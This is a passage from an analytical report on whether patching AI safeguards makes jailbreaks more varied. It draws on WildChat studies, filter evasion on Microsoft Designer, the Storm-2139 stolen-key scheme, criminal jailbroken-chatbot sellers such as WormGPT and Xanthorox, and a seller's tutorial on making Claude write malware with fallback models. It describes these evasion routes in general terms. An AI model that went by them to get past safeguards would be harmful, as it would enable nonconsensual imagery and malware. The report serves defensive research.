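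Creo and colleagues also warn that if there is such a ceiling and ordinary users can't invent highly complex jailbreaks, academics may be the only source of them, and a published attack could spread widely before developers respond. The copying in WildChat makes that spread plausible. But it is doubtful that academics are the only source, because outsiders in Anthropic's public challenge also found a way past all eight questions on a well-defended model.

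### What a toxicity score misses

The sorting rule is a bigger problem, because jailbreaks can be polite and toxicity tools are bad at spotting polite ones. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled prompts that people had sent to Vicuna, an open chatbot, and checked how many of the jailbreaks existing tools would flag. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 10.5 per cent and Perspective, another widely used tool, caught 1.2 per cent. A model that the researchers trained on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, caught 4.7 per cent. They did not test Detoxify, which Creo and colleagues used for most of their datasets, but its developers also trained it on Jigsaw comments.

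Missed jailbreaks are counted as normal conversations, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. This must have happened to some extent in WildChat. In April and May 2023, Zhao and colleagues' detectors flagged a larger share of the model's answers than of users' prompts, so some toxic answers must have followed prompts the detectors didn't flag.

The rule also counts conversations that involve no jailbreak. It records a failed jailbreak when a user swears at the chatbot and gets a courteous reply, and a successful one when a user asks directly for an explicit story and gets it. The second case is probably common, since 89 per cent of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged in WildChat were sexual. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found that more than a third of over 500,000 English WildChat conversations involved fiction, including erotica,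 and that heavy users dominated these conversations. If many of the supposed jailbreaks are ordinary requests for stories, that would help explain why they are about as complex as ordinary requests.

### Complexity is not variety

Even with perfect sorting, the study would not measure diversification. Suppose every jailbreak in May is a 200-word role-play, and in July jailbreaks are split evenly among ten families, each with prompts of about the same length and vocabulary. The effective number of families rises from 1 to 10, but the complexity scores may not change. Conversely, if everyone adds three paragraphs of backstory to the same role-play, length increases while the number of families stays at 1.

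The jailbreak attempts in the logs are varied by at least one count. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports 5,688 distinct clusters of jailbreak tactics in 16,854 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, the two datasets that make up most of Creo and colleagues' collection. These clusters are much narrower than families. GPT-4 extracted the tactics, starting from 35 that researchers had identified by hand, and found about six in the average prompt. The count also combines prompts from all dates, so it doesn't show whether variety rose or fell. Sorting the WildChat prompts into families month by month would be a much better test than any of the 12 complexity measures of whether model updates make attacks more varied.

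### The drop in June 2023

The claim about change over time depends entirely on WildChat, because the other datasets either lack dates or cover short periods. The version Zhao and colleagues describe runs from April 2023 through April 2024. Creo and colleagues found that the toxicity of the model's answers fell in June 2023, with a delta of −0.217, and stayed lower apart from a small rise in the last month. They attribute both changes to model updates.

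The complexity of users' messages stayed flat, with an average delta of −0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.010. Their toxicity varied more, with an average delta of −0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.18, so in some months it differed by nearly as much as the model's answers did in June.

Zhao and colleagues had already linked the fall in toxic answers to an OpenAI update on 27 June. That is plausible, but there are a few reasons for doubt:

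- An update on 27 June could affect only the last four days of the month. It fits if the "June" figure compares June with July, but not if it compares May with June.
- WildChat's GPT-4 service had no traffic from July to October 2023 because the researchers had suspended it to save money. The mix of models, and perhaps of users, therefore changed at almost the same time as the update.
- Shen and colleagues found the June version of GPT-3.5 almost as easy to jailbreak as the March one. Both findings could be right if the update made the model refuse more direct requests for sexual content but did little against known jailbreaks.

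WildChat also has no comparison model that went without an update, so it cannot show what would have happened otherwise.

A few inventive users would barely change these averages. If 1 prompt in 100 after an update uses a new technique and scores higher than every earlier prompt, while the other 99 are like the old ones, Cliff's delta is 0.01. The change would count as negligible until the new technique accounted for 15 per cent of prompts. In Shen and colleagues' data, long-term jailbreakers made up a much smaller share of accounts than that.

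The remaining, fairly narrow result is that WildChat users as a whole did not start writing longer or more intricate prompts after June 2023. This still weakens the first of the four hypotheses, that patches force attackers to invent, at least if it means that ordinary users respond with more elaborate attacks. It provides little evidence about experts or about simple new attacks. It also doesn't show whether patches discourage or displace people, because a subsample with a fixed quota for each type of conversation is a poor guide to how many people were still attempting jailbreaks.

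### Later studies of the same logs

Researchers have since looked at what individual users do after a refusal. This bears more directly on whether patching makes attacks more varied, because a refusal is usually how a user finds out that a jailbreak has stopped working.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated the effect of a refusal itself by comparing cases where a chatbot refused a prompt with cases where it answered a nearly identical one. Kireyev got precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and user group from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message in that conversation. The other six showed no clear effect.

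In one unusually persistent group of GPT-3.5 users, 78 per cent of messages sent after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. Jailbreak tactics appeared in 17.3 per cent of these messages, against 4.6 per cent after the model had complied. The prompts in this comparison weren't matched for similarity, so part of the gap may come from differences in who gets refused. Still, it suggests that refusals lead some people to stop and others to try harder, which an average across all users would hide.

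*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) tracked how WildChat users revised their requests for stories. It linked prompts with similar wording into chains of revisions, and 94 per cent of the revised prompts came from a different conversation than the previous version. Some of the people who seem to leave in Kireyev's data may therefore have started again in a new chat. After a refusal, 17 per cent of sensitive prompts were plain repeats of an earlier one, compared with 8 per cent after other answers.

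In 83 per cent of the chains that contained a jailbreak, the opening prompt already had one. Deshmukh and colleagues take this to mean that people usually jailbreak from the start instead of in reaction to a refusal, which fits with users pasting in prompts they found online. But the method only links prompts that share much of their wording, so a completely different attack sent after a refusal would count as the opening prompt of a new chain. The finding is therefore good evidence that few users add a jailbreak to a prompt that has just failed, but weak evidence about how often users invent new attacks.

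Another study supports the idea that users get stuck, though it covers everyday phrasing, not jailbreaks. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, found that regular WildChat users settled on two to four ways of wording their requests within about five sessions. However, 246 users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to vary their wording again. These users had chosen to switch to a new model and were not responding to a patch. If jailbreakers behave the same way, a new release could lead them to experiment even if it blocked none of their old prompts, as the fourth hypothesis predicts.

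In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) tracked about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that individuals barely changed their habits. The larger shifts in overall use came from new users who behaved differently from the start. A new kind of jailbreak that appears after an update might likewise come from people who never used the old one.

Hicke and Tomlinson also warn against treating WildChat as typical. It has too many heavy users, and its later months contain large numbers of automated prompts, so they left out everything from September 2024 onward in their main analysis. The largest public release runs to July 2025 but, as *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes, excludes conversations flagged as toxic. Anyone who repeated Creo and colleagues' study on that release would be missing most of the conversations that the original study counted as jailbreaks.

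## Microsoft's image generators: new filters, workarounds and stolen keys

Image generators are more useful than chat logs for studying what a group does when a trick its members share stops working, because people post the pictures and compare prompts on forums, while chat logs record individual users. Microsoft tightened the filters on one of its generators in January 2024, after users made fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift. Six months later, it found a group using stolen customer credentials to reach its image models, and took the group to court. No source shows that the filter change caused the thefts.

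### The Designer fix of January 2024

Microsoft Designer is a free tool that turns a written description into a picture, using the technology behind OpenAI's DALL-E. Months before the Swift case, users of far-right forums were sharing ways around the filters on Bing Image Creator, another Microsoft tool, to make racist pictures, according to Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023).

Graphika, a company that studies social networks, later traced the Swift images to 4chan, an anonymous message board. Graphika's dates appear in The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024). SiliconANGLE (2024) covered the fix on 29 January. The last entry below comes from Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says*.

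| Date in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 January | The first sexually explicit AI image of Swift appeared in a 4chan thread |
| 17 and 18 January | The images reached Telegram, then X |
| 25 January | The news site 404 Media reported that they came from 4chan and a Telegram group |
| 26 January | Microsoft told 404 Media it was investigating |
| 29 January | News sites reported that Designer had new protections |
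| 30 January | People were still requesting fakes of Swift |

Microsoft acted within four days of the first news report but 23 days after the first image. Publicity seems to have determined when it issued the patch, since it could have found the 4chan thread weeks earlier.

Microsoft gave few details of what it changed. According to Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes*, the company said it had strengthened its text filtering, which checks the wording of a request. 404 Media then confirmed that the old loopholes no longer worked, and its check is the most clearly dated evidence of this.

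Microsoft also said it had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters, and that it could not reproduce the images. OpenAI said the images did not come from ChatGPT or its programming interface, according to CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge*. Both statements could be true even if people made the images with Designer, because a filter that looks for explicit words can work as intended and still pass a request that contains none. But the evidence that the group used Designer is stronger than the evidence that any particular image came from it. In its first report, quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*, 404 Media said only that a free Microsoft tool was among those the Telegram group used.

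The old techniques were all forms of rewording. Users disguised a celebrity's name or described a scene without the words the filter checked for. These tricks all work because the image model can interpret a meaning that the filter misses, so they belong to one family under this report's definitions.

It is much harder to establish how soon anyone got past the new filter. Bloomberg, The New York Times, CBS and Thurrott give no date for a successful workaround, and VentureBeat's *Microsoft adds new restrictions to Designer AI* leaves open whether users would find one. The requests on 30 January show that people still wanted the images, but not that anyone made them. 4chan users could plausibly have got past the new filter within days by rewording their prompts again, but these reports don't show that they did.

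Better evidence of quick rewording comes from before the January fix. Bloomberg reports that 4chan users had for weeks held daily competitions to find words and phrases that would get past the filters of popular image generators. The fix can't have caused these earlier contests. Smaller filter changes that Microsoft never announced may have prompted some of the rewording, but contestants needed new entries every day whether or not the filter had changed. This fits the hypothesis that how quickly people invent workarounds has little to do with patches.

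A patch can also change who gets hurt without changing the techniques. VentureBeat cites critics who thought Microsoft's changes might stop fakes of celebrities but still allow fakes of less famous people. If so, someone blocked from making an image of Swift could use much the same prompt to make one of a lesser-known singer, and the number of attack families would stay the same.

### Filters as part of a game

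Graphika described the 4chan contests as a game. According to The New York Times, the thread's instructions told users to share "tips and tricks to find new ways to bypass filters" and ended with "Good luck, be creative." Users whose images impressed the others received compliments and requests for their prompts. Cristina López G., a senior analyst at Graphika, said participants saw new restrictions as "just another obstacle to 'defeat.'"

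A new filter affects these players differently from people who only want a picture. Someone who thinks a picture is worth 20 minutes of effort will give up or try another tool if the filter raises the time needed from five minutes to an hour. A player who spends that hour and succeeds may get more credit than before, because fewer people can do it. But if nobody could beat a filter for months, players would presumably move to an easier target.

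Once a player posts a working prompt, people who had given up can copy it in a minute. How long a filter keeps casual users out therefore depends on how quickly players get past it and whether they share the prompt. The 4chan thread encouraged sharing, so even a few players are important.

Players and casual users should also differ in where they go after a patch. Someone who only wants a picture has good reason to switch to an open-weight image model with no filter. A player has much less reason to switch, because players get credit for beating filters and that model has none. A patch might therefore drive away most users and leave those who most enjoy evading the filter. If most of those who left had been copying the same popular prompts, the effective number of families would rise even if nobody invented a new attack.

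There are reasons to be cautious about treating this as a game. One 4chan user complained that a prompt had produced a celebrity in a swimsuit instead of nude, so at least some participants cared about the picture as well as the challenge. The thread's instructions asked for "new ways" past the filters, but the contests Bloomberg describes were about finding words and phrases. Rewarding novelty may only produce more variants, because a new wording is enough to win that day's round.

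People were still finding ways around image generators' safeguards in early 2026, when 404 Media's Emanuel Maiberg wrote that he had followed a Telegram community that does this for a couple of years. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* quotes Maiberg as expecting abuse of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to get much worse, judging by the exploits that members were posting. This may not be the community that used Designer. Its members may have turned to Grok because other tools were better protected, or simply because any new image generator attracts attention.

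Grok also shows that many people will make such images when it takes little effort. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that on 31 December 2025 the AI detection company Copyleaks found about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream of Grok pictures it was watching. Probably few of the people making them were skilled at evading filters. Filters may therefore do a lot of good by stopping casual users, even if they never discourage the players.

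### Storm-2139 and the stolen keys

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images. An API key works like a password for software. These keys gave access to Azure OpenAI Service, which businesses use to run OpenAI's models, including DALL-E, on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that a group stole keys from several customers and used them, with its own software, to generate thousands of harmful images. Many were sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

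Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. In Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, the company divides it into three tiers:

- Creators wrote the software that made the abuse possible.
- Providers adapted the software and supplied it to others, often with different levels of service and payment.
- Users typed the requests and received the images.

With this arrangement, very few people need to invent their own attacks. According to the complaint, the software let less skilled users exploit stolen keys without writing any code. If Microsoft changed a filter, one creator could in principle update the software for everybody, so a large number of users might share a single technique.

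A stolen key gets a person into the service, but using one isn't a jailbreak because it doesn't make the model do anything it shouldn't. The group still had to get past Azure's content filters. The group's software showed users when a filter had rejected a request, and Microsoft says this feedback, along with other features, helped the group work out how to get around the filters.

The key did protect the group from account bans. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* printed a statement in which Microsoft warned that people who repeatedly broke the rules on Designer could lose access. On Azure, Microsoft emails the customer when it confirms abuse and may suspend the customer's access if the abuse continues. When the key is stolen, that customer is the victim of the theft, so the person sending the requests can fail many times without risking their own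 account. That makes experimenting easier, however often the defender makes updates.

Microsoft's tightening of its free tools may not be what led people to use stolen Azure keys. The dates allow for a link, since the complaint says only that the scheme began some time before July 2024. But Microsoft also alleges that the group wanted to avoid paying for the service, which is a reason to steal keys however strong the filters are. Three of the seven alleged users in the complaint did not appear to have made any prohibited content. One defendant had also allegedly adapted the software for Google's cloud, using what looked like stolen Google credentials, and other criminals resell stolen access to language models.

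### Suing people instead of blocking prompts

Microsoft stopped this use of the keys in September 2024 by cancelling and replacing them. According to the complaint, the group was active from 26 July to at least 17 September, so the keys worked for nearly eight weeks. Microsoft told the court that the group would probably resume if it obtained more stolen keys. The group's software and prompts might then work as well as before, because replacing the keys didn't strengthen the filters.

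Microsoft then sued ten unidentified defendants in a Virginia federal court on 19 December 2024. The judge authorised Microsoft to seize a website that the company called instrumental to the scheme, and the filings became public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025) reports that Microsoft amended its complaint on 27 February to name four people, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

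Microsoft says that people in channels it was monitoring quickly began to speculate about who the unnamed defendants were and to blame one another. Its lawyers received emails from suspected members accusing others, including one dated 11 January, the day after the filings became public. Other members posted the lawyers' names, personal information and photographs.

Microsoft considers this evidence of a powerful deterrent. The accusations suggest that members had stopped trusting one another, which matters in a group where users depend on providers and providers depend on creators. But Microsoft has an interest in the lawsuit appearing to work, and it has not published counts of harmful images from before and after the seizure. People who fear a lawsuit may also move to channels that Microsoft isn't watching, which would look much like quitting.

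Microsoft changed Designer's filter within days, and the change applied to every user, including people the company could never have identified. Its lawsuit against Storm-2139 came almost five months after it discovered the group's abuse, targeted about a dozen people and blocked no prompts. However, a lawsuit may deter people who bypass filters for fun, whom a stricter filter only encourages, because praise on a forum doesn't make up for the risk of being named in court. The Storm-2139 case doesn't really test this, since the group's providers were selling a service.

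Some of Microsoft's other cases better show what seizures can do. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* estimates that fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60 per cent after it seized the infrastructure of Storm-1152, a group that sold fake Microsoft accounts. That is a large reduction, but a lot of fraud remains. In its case against pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a security-testing tool popular with criminals, Microsoft continually looks for new infrastructure that replaces what it has taken down, so seizures, like patches, may need to be repeated regularly.

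By mid-2026 the same list credited the Storm-2139 case with cutting off the group's revenue but mentioned no judgment or arrests. It reported arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for two other operations, both sellers of phishing kits.

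## Criminal sellers of jailbroken AI

Storm-2139's providers sold access to Microsoft's image models. Similar businesses sell chatbots, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, that supposedly answer anything. Their customers want phishing emails, malware or scam scripts, and would rather pay for a working tool than learn to jailbreak a model themselves. When a developer patches a jailbreak that one of these products depends on, the seller has to get the product working again, and the customers may never learn about the patch.

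### How the business works

Training a capable model from scratch costs far more than most criminals can afford, so sellers nearly always use someone else's. According to ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026), most products are a mainstream model with a jailbreak added, ordinary access to a mainstream model at a marked-up price, or a fraud in which the seller takes the money and disappears. ThreatDown, which sells security services, calls models that criminals built themselves "vanishingly rare".

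A product with a jailbreak added is usually a wrapper, which is a website or Telegram bot that passes the customer's messages to the model. The wrapper adds hidden instructions, called a system prompt, that contain the jailbreak. A seller can also use an open-weight model whose safeguards somebody has removed. This needs no jailbreak, but the seller has to pay for the computers that run the model.

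Suppose a developer patches the jailbreak inside a wrapper with 1,000 subscribers. All the subscribers lose the service at once, and the seller will lose their fees unless the service is restored soon. The seller can reword the jailbreak, find a new one, or send the same messages to another company's model. Changing models may take little more than a new API key and a few changed lines of code, and customers would still see the same website.

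This makes the developer's records harder to interpret. If the seller replaces a role-play jailbreak with one that uses encoding, 1,000 people appear to switch to a different family of jailbreaks on the same day, although only one person made the change. If the seller switches to another supplier, 1,000 attackers disappear from the records, as if they had given up because of the patch.

Selling a jailbreak also exposes it, because the wrapper sends much the same hidden text with every request. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes two products that used the WormGPT name. One relied on Grok, which xAI runs on its own servers, so xAI could in theory recognise the hidden instructions and cancel the seller's keys. The other used Mixtral, an open-weight model that a seller can run without the involvement of its developer, Mistral.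 A patch can therefore hurt only the seller using Grok.

### Fourteen services in 2023

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed early count. It searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums from November 2022 to October 2023 and found 14 paid services. It also found 198 free projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where people can build and share their own chatbots. Together, the services and projects used eight underlying models and 182 jailbreak prompts.

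Monthly subscriptions cost about $65 to $199, while one service charged 78 cents for 50 messages. The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, asked each for malicious code, and checked in March 2024 whether each service was still running.

| Service | Price in 2023 | Underlying model | Answers that contained code (%) | Running in March 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Not named; used a jailbreak | 52 | Yes |
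| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Not named; used a jailbreak | 24 | Yes |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 14 | Yes |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 35 | No, website closed |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 78 | No, website closed |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 100 | No, model retired |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 100 | No, model retired |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 89 | No, model retired |
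| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | 90 | Yes |

The last four services in the table used models that the researchers class as uncensored, and produced code at least 89 per cent of the time. The other five produced code between 14 and 78 per cent of the time. Safeguards therefore made the products worse even when the seller had a jailbreak, which gave sellers a good reason to look for models that didn't need one.

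None of the five closures followed a patch as this report defines it. DarkGPT, Evil-GPT and WolfGPT stopped working because OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024. Their sellers could have switched to another model, but apparently didn't. Part of the reason may be that Evil-GPT and WolfGPT were sold for a single payment, so repairing them would have earned their sellers nothing more from existing customers. A seller who charges a monthly subscription would lose more income by leaving the product broken.

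WormGPT was the best-known service. Lin and colleagues traced $28,325 in payments to its two cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023. But they paid for WormGPT themselves and never received access, and other buyers complained of the same thing. The payments therefore show that people would pay for the name, but are much weaker evidence that buyers got a working product. The original WormGPT used an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so no patch could have stopped it. According to The Record, it shut down after the journalist Brian Krebs revealed who had made it.

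The 182 prompts are also less varied than one might expect from their number. Lin and colleagues compared the prompts' vocabulary with that of 744 public jailbreaks and found similar themes, such as characters who break rules. EscapeGPT's hidden instructions closely resembled a role-play prompt on Jailbreak Chat, the site Alex Albert started. At least some sellers were probably charging for variants of prompts that anyone could copy for free.

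Fourteen services are far too few to show a trend. The number of listings rose from two to 12 in July and August 2023, but WormGPT was in the news then, and a handful of people seeking the same publicity could account for the whole rise. The survival rate is just as uncertain, because even if the nine services were a random sample, four survivors would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14 to 79 per cent. Listings are no better a guide to survival, because 24 of the 25 the researchers found were still up in March 2024, when most of the services they had obtained no longer worked.

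The free projects could have provided a better test. Of the 198, 174 used GPT-3.5, and in November 2023 OpenAI released the version that blocked most of the jailbreaks Shen and colleagues tried. Retesting the projects a few months later, and comparing those 174 with the 24 that didn't use GPT-3.5, might have shown how many makers reworded their prompts, changed models or gave up. Lin and colleagues report only that 150 projects were still available in March 2024, but a project's page can stay online after its jailbreak stops working.

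### Conflicting accounts of the market in 2026

By 2026, several security companies had published conflicting descriptions of this market. In January, Trend Micro's Ciancaglini and Sancho wrote in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* that the market was settling down, since a few sellers had lasted and new brands no longer appeared every week. Most sellers still offered jailbroken versions of commercial models.

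Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers January to June, reports that criminals increasingly run altered open-weight models on their own machines, so they don't have to buy access from a seller or ask for help on a forum.

Two other companies describe a large and disorderly trade. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* lists jailbreak prompts, discounted accounts, subscriptions to "dark" chatbots and directories of uncensored models. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) calls the market volatile and says that most of the names ending in "GPT" are disposable labels. Its examples include DarkGPT, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT, BadGPT and EscapeGPT. Lin and colleagues found that all five had stopped working by March 2024, so either someone revived them or, more likely, new sellers took the old names. The number of brands is therefore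 a poor guide to how many sellers there are or how long they last.

These accounts are mostly compatible. A few wrappers might keep their customers for years while dozens of imitators come and go, and experienced criminals might stop using both. Trend Micro described established sellers at the end of 2025, whereas ReliaQuest and Rapid7 included stolen accounts and other goods besides jailbroken chatbots. The market may also have changed in the first half of 2026.

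Flashpoint says that criminals are systematically developing their own malicious models, which conflicts with findings by Trend Micro, ReliaQuest and ThreatDown that criminals rely overwhelmingly on existing ones. Some of the conflict may be about wording, since a criminal who alters an open-weight model could call the result custom-made. But Flashpoint's claim is harder to prove, because a company that monitors forums and chat channels would see less activity whether people had moved to private machines and stopped talking about their work or had lost interest.

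All these firms sell security, and their conclusions often suit their products. Flashpoint tells customers they need intelligence from closed criminal communities, and it sells that intelligence. Trend Micro's researchers recommend filtering chatbots' inputs and outputs, and mention that the company has such a filter. ThreatDown says offline models make it more important to monitor individual computers, which is part of its business. The firms may still be right, but they have more to gain from describing a growing threat than a shrinking one, and outsiders can't check most of their data.

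University researchers Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, used a Cambridge archive of cybercrime forums to follow discussions of AI from November 2022 to July 2026. Talk of "dark" AI products had declined since early 2024, and people mostly discussed jailbreaking mainstream models instead. The researchers found very little discussion of anyone using the dark products successfully. The makers of one much-publicised chatbot admitted that a well-known jailbreak would do the same job.

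This supports Trend Micro's view that there are fewer new brands, and it casts doubt on the larger claims about criminal chatbots. However, the archive covers forums that anyone can join. Flashpoint found that sellers were concentrated on messaging services such as Telegram, so some of the decline on forums may be due to advertising moving elsewhere.

### Xanthorox loses its accounts

Xanthorox's creator announced it in October 2024 and charged $300 a month for what was supposedly a custom model on private servers. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested it for Trend Micro in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* and found that its hidden instructions were largely a jailbreak, which a seller would hardly need for a model he had trained himself. Its responses also identified it as a version of Google's Gemini. Chatbots are often wrong about which model they are, but Google confirmed that the service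 had been using its models.

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that Xanthorox used several commercial products, including Gemini, and that Google had disabled all the accounts and projects it could link to the service. Xanthorox still had a website and advertised prices when ThreatDown and Rapid7 examined it in June.

Closing accounts doesn't fix the jailbreak, so the seller could have opened new accounts and used the same hidden instructions, or relied more on other suppliers. ThreatDown found traces of Google Cloud, xAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba among the four criminal storefronts it examined in June. Its evidence came from website code and network records, which don't prove which model answered a customer's question or whether the product still worked. But nothing in these reports suggests that the seller had to invent a new method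 to stay in business.

A tool built from the start on models from several developers may still work if one of them blocks it. KawaiiGPT, a free tool that security companies began to report on in late 2025, relied on DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2, according to Ciancaglini and Sancho.

Suppliers can also limit a product without shutting it down. Xanthorox couldn't search the internet, and its seller threatened in the terms to ban customers who made phishing sites. Sancho and colleagues suggest that the seller may have left out features that would have attracted Google's attention. If so, the seller's fear of detection made the product less useful to criminals even while the jailbreak worked.

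### Trim's fallback models

A Russian-speaking seller called Trim went from giving away advice to promoting a product in just over three months. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), written for the security company Cato Networks, follows Trim's posts. On 13 March 2026, Trim used a Russian-language cybercrime forum to post a tutorial on getting Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, to write malware.

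In the tutorial, Trim also recommended three Chinese models to use when Claude refused: Kimi, GLM-5 and MiniMax 2.5. As a last resort, readers could rent a server for $3 an hour and run a copy of GLM-5 with its refusals removed. Displacement could therefore happen one request at a time, with a reader trying Claude first, moving to another model when it refused, and returning to Claude for the next task. A developer would have trouble telling this reader from someone who had given up, and the reader might never need to learn a new jailbreak.

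Trim also told readers where to buy Claude keys for $4. Cheap keys make account bans less effective, as stolen keys did for Storm-2139. But the $4 keys might be worthless, since Hughes and colleagues saw a clear increase in fake offers of Claude access during 2026.

On 21 June, Trim returned with an automated tool for finding weaknesses in websites. The tool used Claude Opus 4.8 to work on the most serious vulnerabilities and GLM-5, an open-weight model, to write reports. Trim apparently thought GLM-5 was good enough for reports but still wanted Claude for the harder part, and so had a reason to get past Claude's safeguards. This fits the idea that displacement depends on what the other model can do.

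Maor sees Trim as an early example of a trend and concludes that the move from tutorial to product is "dangerously short", which is a lot to infer from one person. Trim was offering free access to the first 50 testers and looking for partners to help make money, so it isn't clear that anyone had paid. Maor also doesn't report testing the product.

### Open-weight models or new jailbreaks

The best evidence that patches displace criminals comes from Hughes and colleagues. Forum users had some early success jailbreaking mainstream chatbots, but after late 2024 they complained that methods were hard to find and usually worked for a week at most. Many then turned to offline models and shared well-established jailbreaks that keep working on them indefinitely. But these models are slower and generally much less capable, and they need expensive hardware.

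ReliaQuest saw a similar shift towards uncensored versions of open-weight models such as Qwen and Mistral. One forum user wrote of GPT models that "their censorship gets stronger and stronger with each update". We would expect complaints like this if patches were driving people away, but forum users often blame updates for failures that have other causes, as the people who wrote DAN prompts may have done in 2023.

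There are now plenty of models to move to. ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (2026) counted 6,644 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, whose names included a label such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". An abliterated model is one whose refusal behaviour someone has removed by editing the model itself. People downloaded the 6,644 models more than 22 million times in the 30 days to 4 July 2026. ThreatDown also gives the number of new ones each month, which adds up as follows:

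| Period | New models labelled as free of safeguards |
|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 288 |
| October to December 2025 | 672 |
| January to March 2026 | 1,368 |
| April to June 2026 | 1,994 |

This is a sevenfold increase in under a year, although the monthly figure peaked at 822 in April and then fell. ThreatDown merged duplicate uploads, which would otherwise have more than doubled the total. It did not test whether the models answer harmful requests. The count also omits models that their publishers had deleted by July 2026, so it probably understates the earlier months.

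The figures are even weaker evidence of why people want these models. Many users are probably hobbyists or people writing erotica, which was the main reason users set off the filters in WildChat. One person or program can also download the same model many times. The increase might have happened without any patches, because developers kept releasing better open-weight models and the tools for removing safeguards may have become easier to use. Linking the increase to patches would require evidence that criminals' use of these models grows faster after a commercial developer tightens its safeguards, which ThreatDown's data can't provide.

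Criminals also have reasons unrelated to jailbreaks to prefer open-weight models. ThreatDown compares these models with GhostGPT, a criminal chatbot that costs $50 a week and sends every request through a company that could record it. A downloaded model is free and private. Someone who cares mainly about cost or secrecy might choose one even if jailbreaks for Claude and ChatGPT kept working.

Some criminals still attack commercial models. Hughes and colleagues found that jailbreaking was still a major topic on the forums in 2026 and that the methods were becoming more elaborate, apparently because companies were blocking the simpler ones. This is some of the better evidence so far that patches change the attacks themselves. But it does not yet show that attacks are becoming more varied, because a more elaborate jailbreak may only combine familiar tricks, and the researchers did not sort the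 methods into families.

Other criminals have found a way to use a strong model without a jailbreak. OpenAI and Anthropic offer security professionals accounts with fewer restrictions on cyber work, and ReliaQuest found criminals trying to buy them. One seller asked $140 for an account, then raised the price to $600, citing high demand. Another forum user claimed to have paid $500. ReliaQuest couldn't verify these offers, but the prices suggest that some criminals think a commercial model is worth paying for even when free ones are available. Buying these accounts is also a form of displacement, because criminals change how they get access to a model while still using the same one.

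The evidence suggests that criminal sellers respond to patches more by switching models than by inventing new jailbreaks. Switching takes less skill, and sellers can do it for all their customers at once. The main obstacle is the quality of the alternatives. In late 2025, Sancho and colleagues still thought that models running on a criminal's own hardware could not match those of the major companies, which left sellers dependent on jailbreaks. That gap may close. ThreatDown cites a May 2026 estimate by Anthropic's chief executive that Chinese models as capable as Claude Mythos would probably be widely available within 6 to 12 months. If those models are open-weight, a patch to a commercial model will keep a given ability away from these sellers only until the open-weight models catch up.

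## Claude Fable 5 in 2026: one patched jailbreak and its aftermath

Criminal sellers can switch models when a jailbreak stops working because another model is usually good enough for their customers. Claude Fable 5 should have been harder to replace because it is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described in June 2026 as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners, and released Fable 5 to the public with the strictest safeguards it had used on any model. Fable 5 is therefore a good case to study for attacks that people invented because of a patch.

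### Three weeks in June

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Fable 5 had new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When one blocked a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

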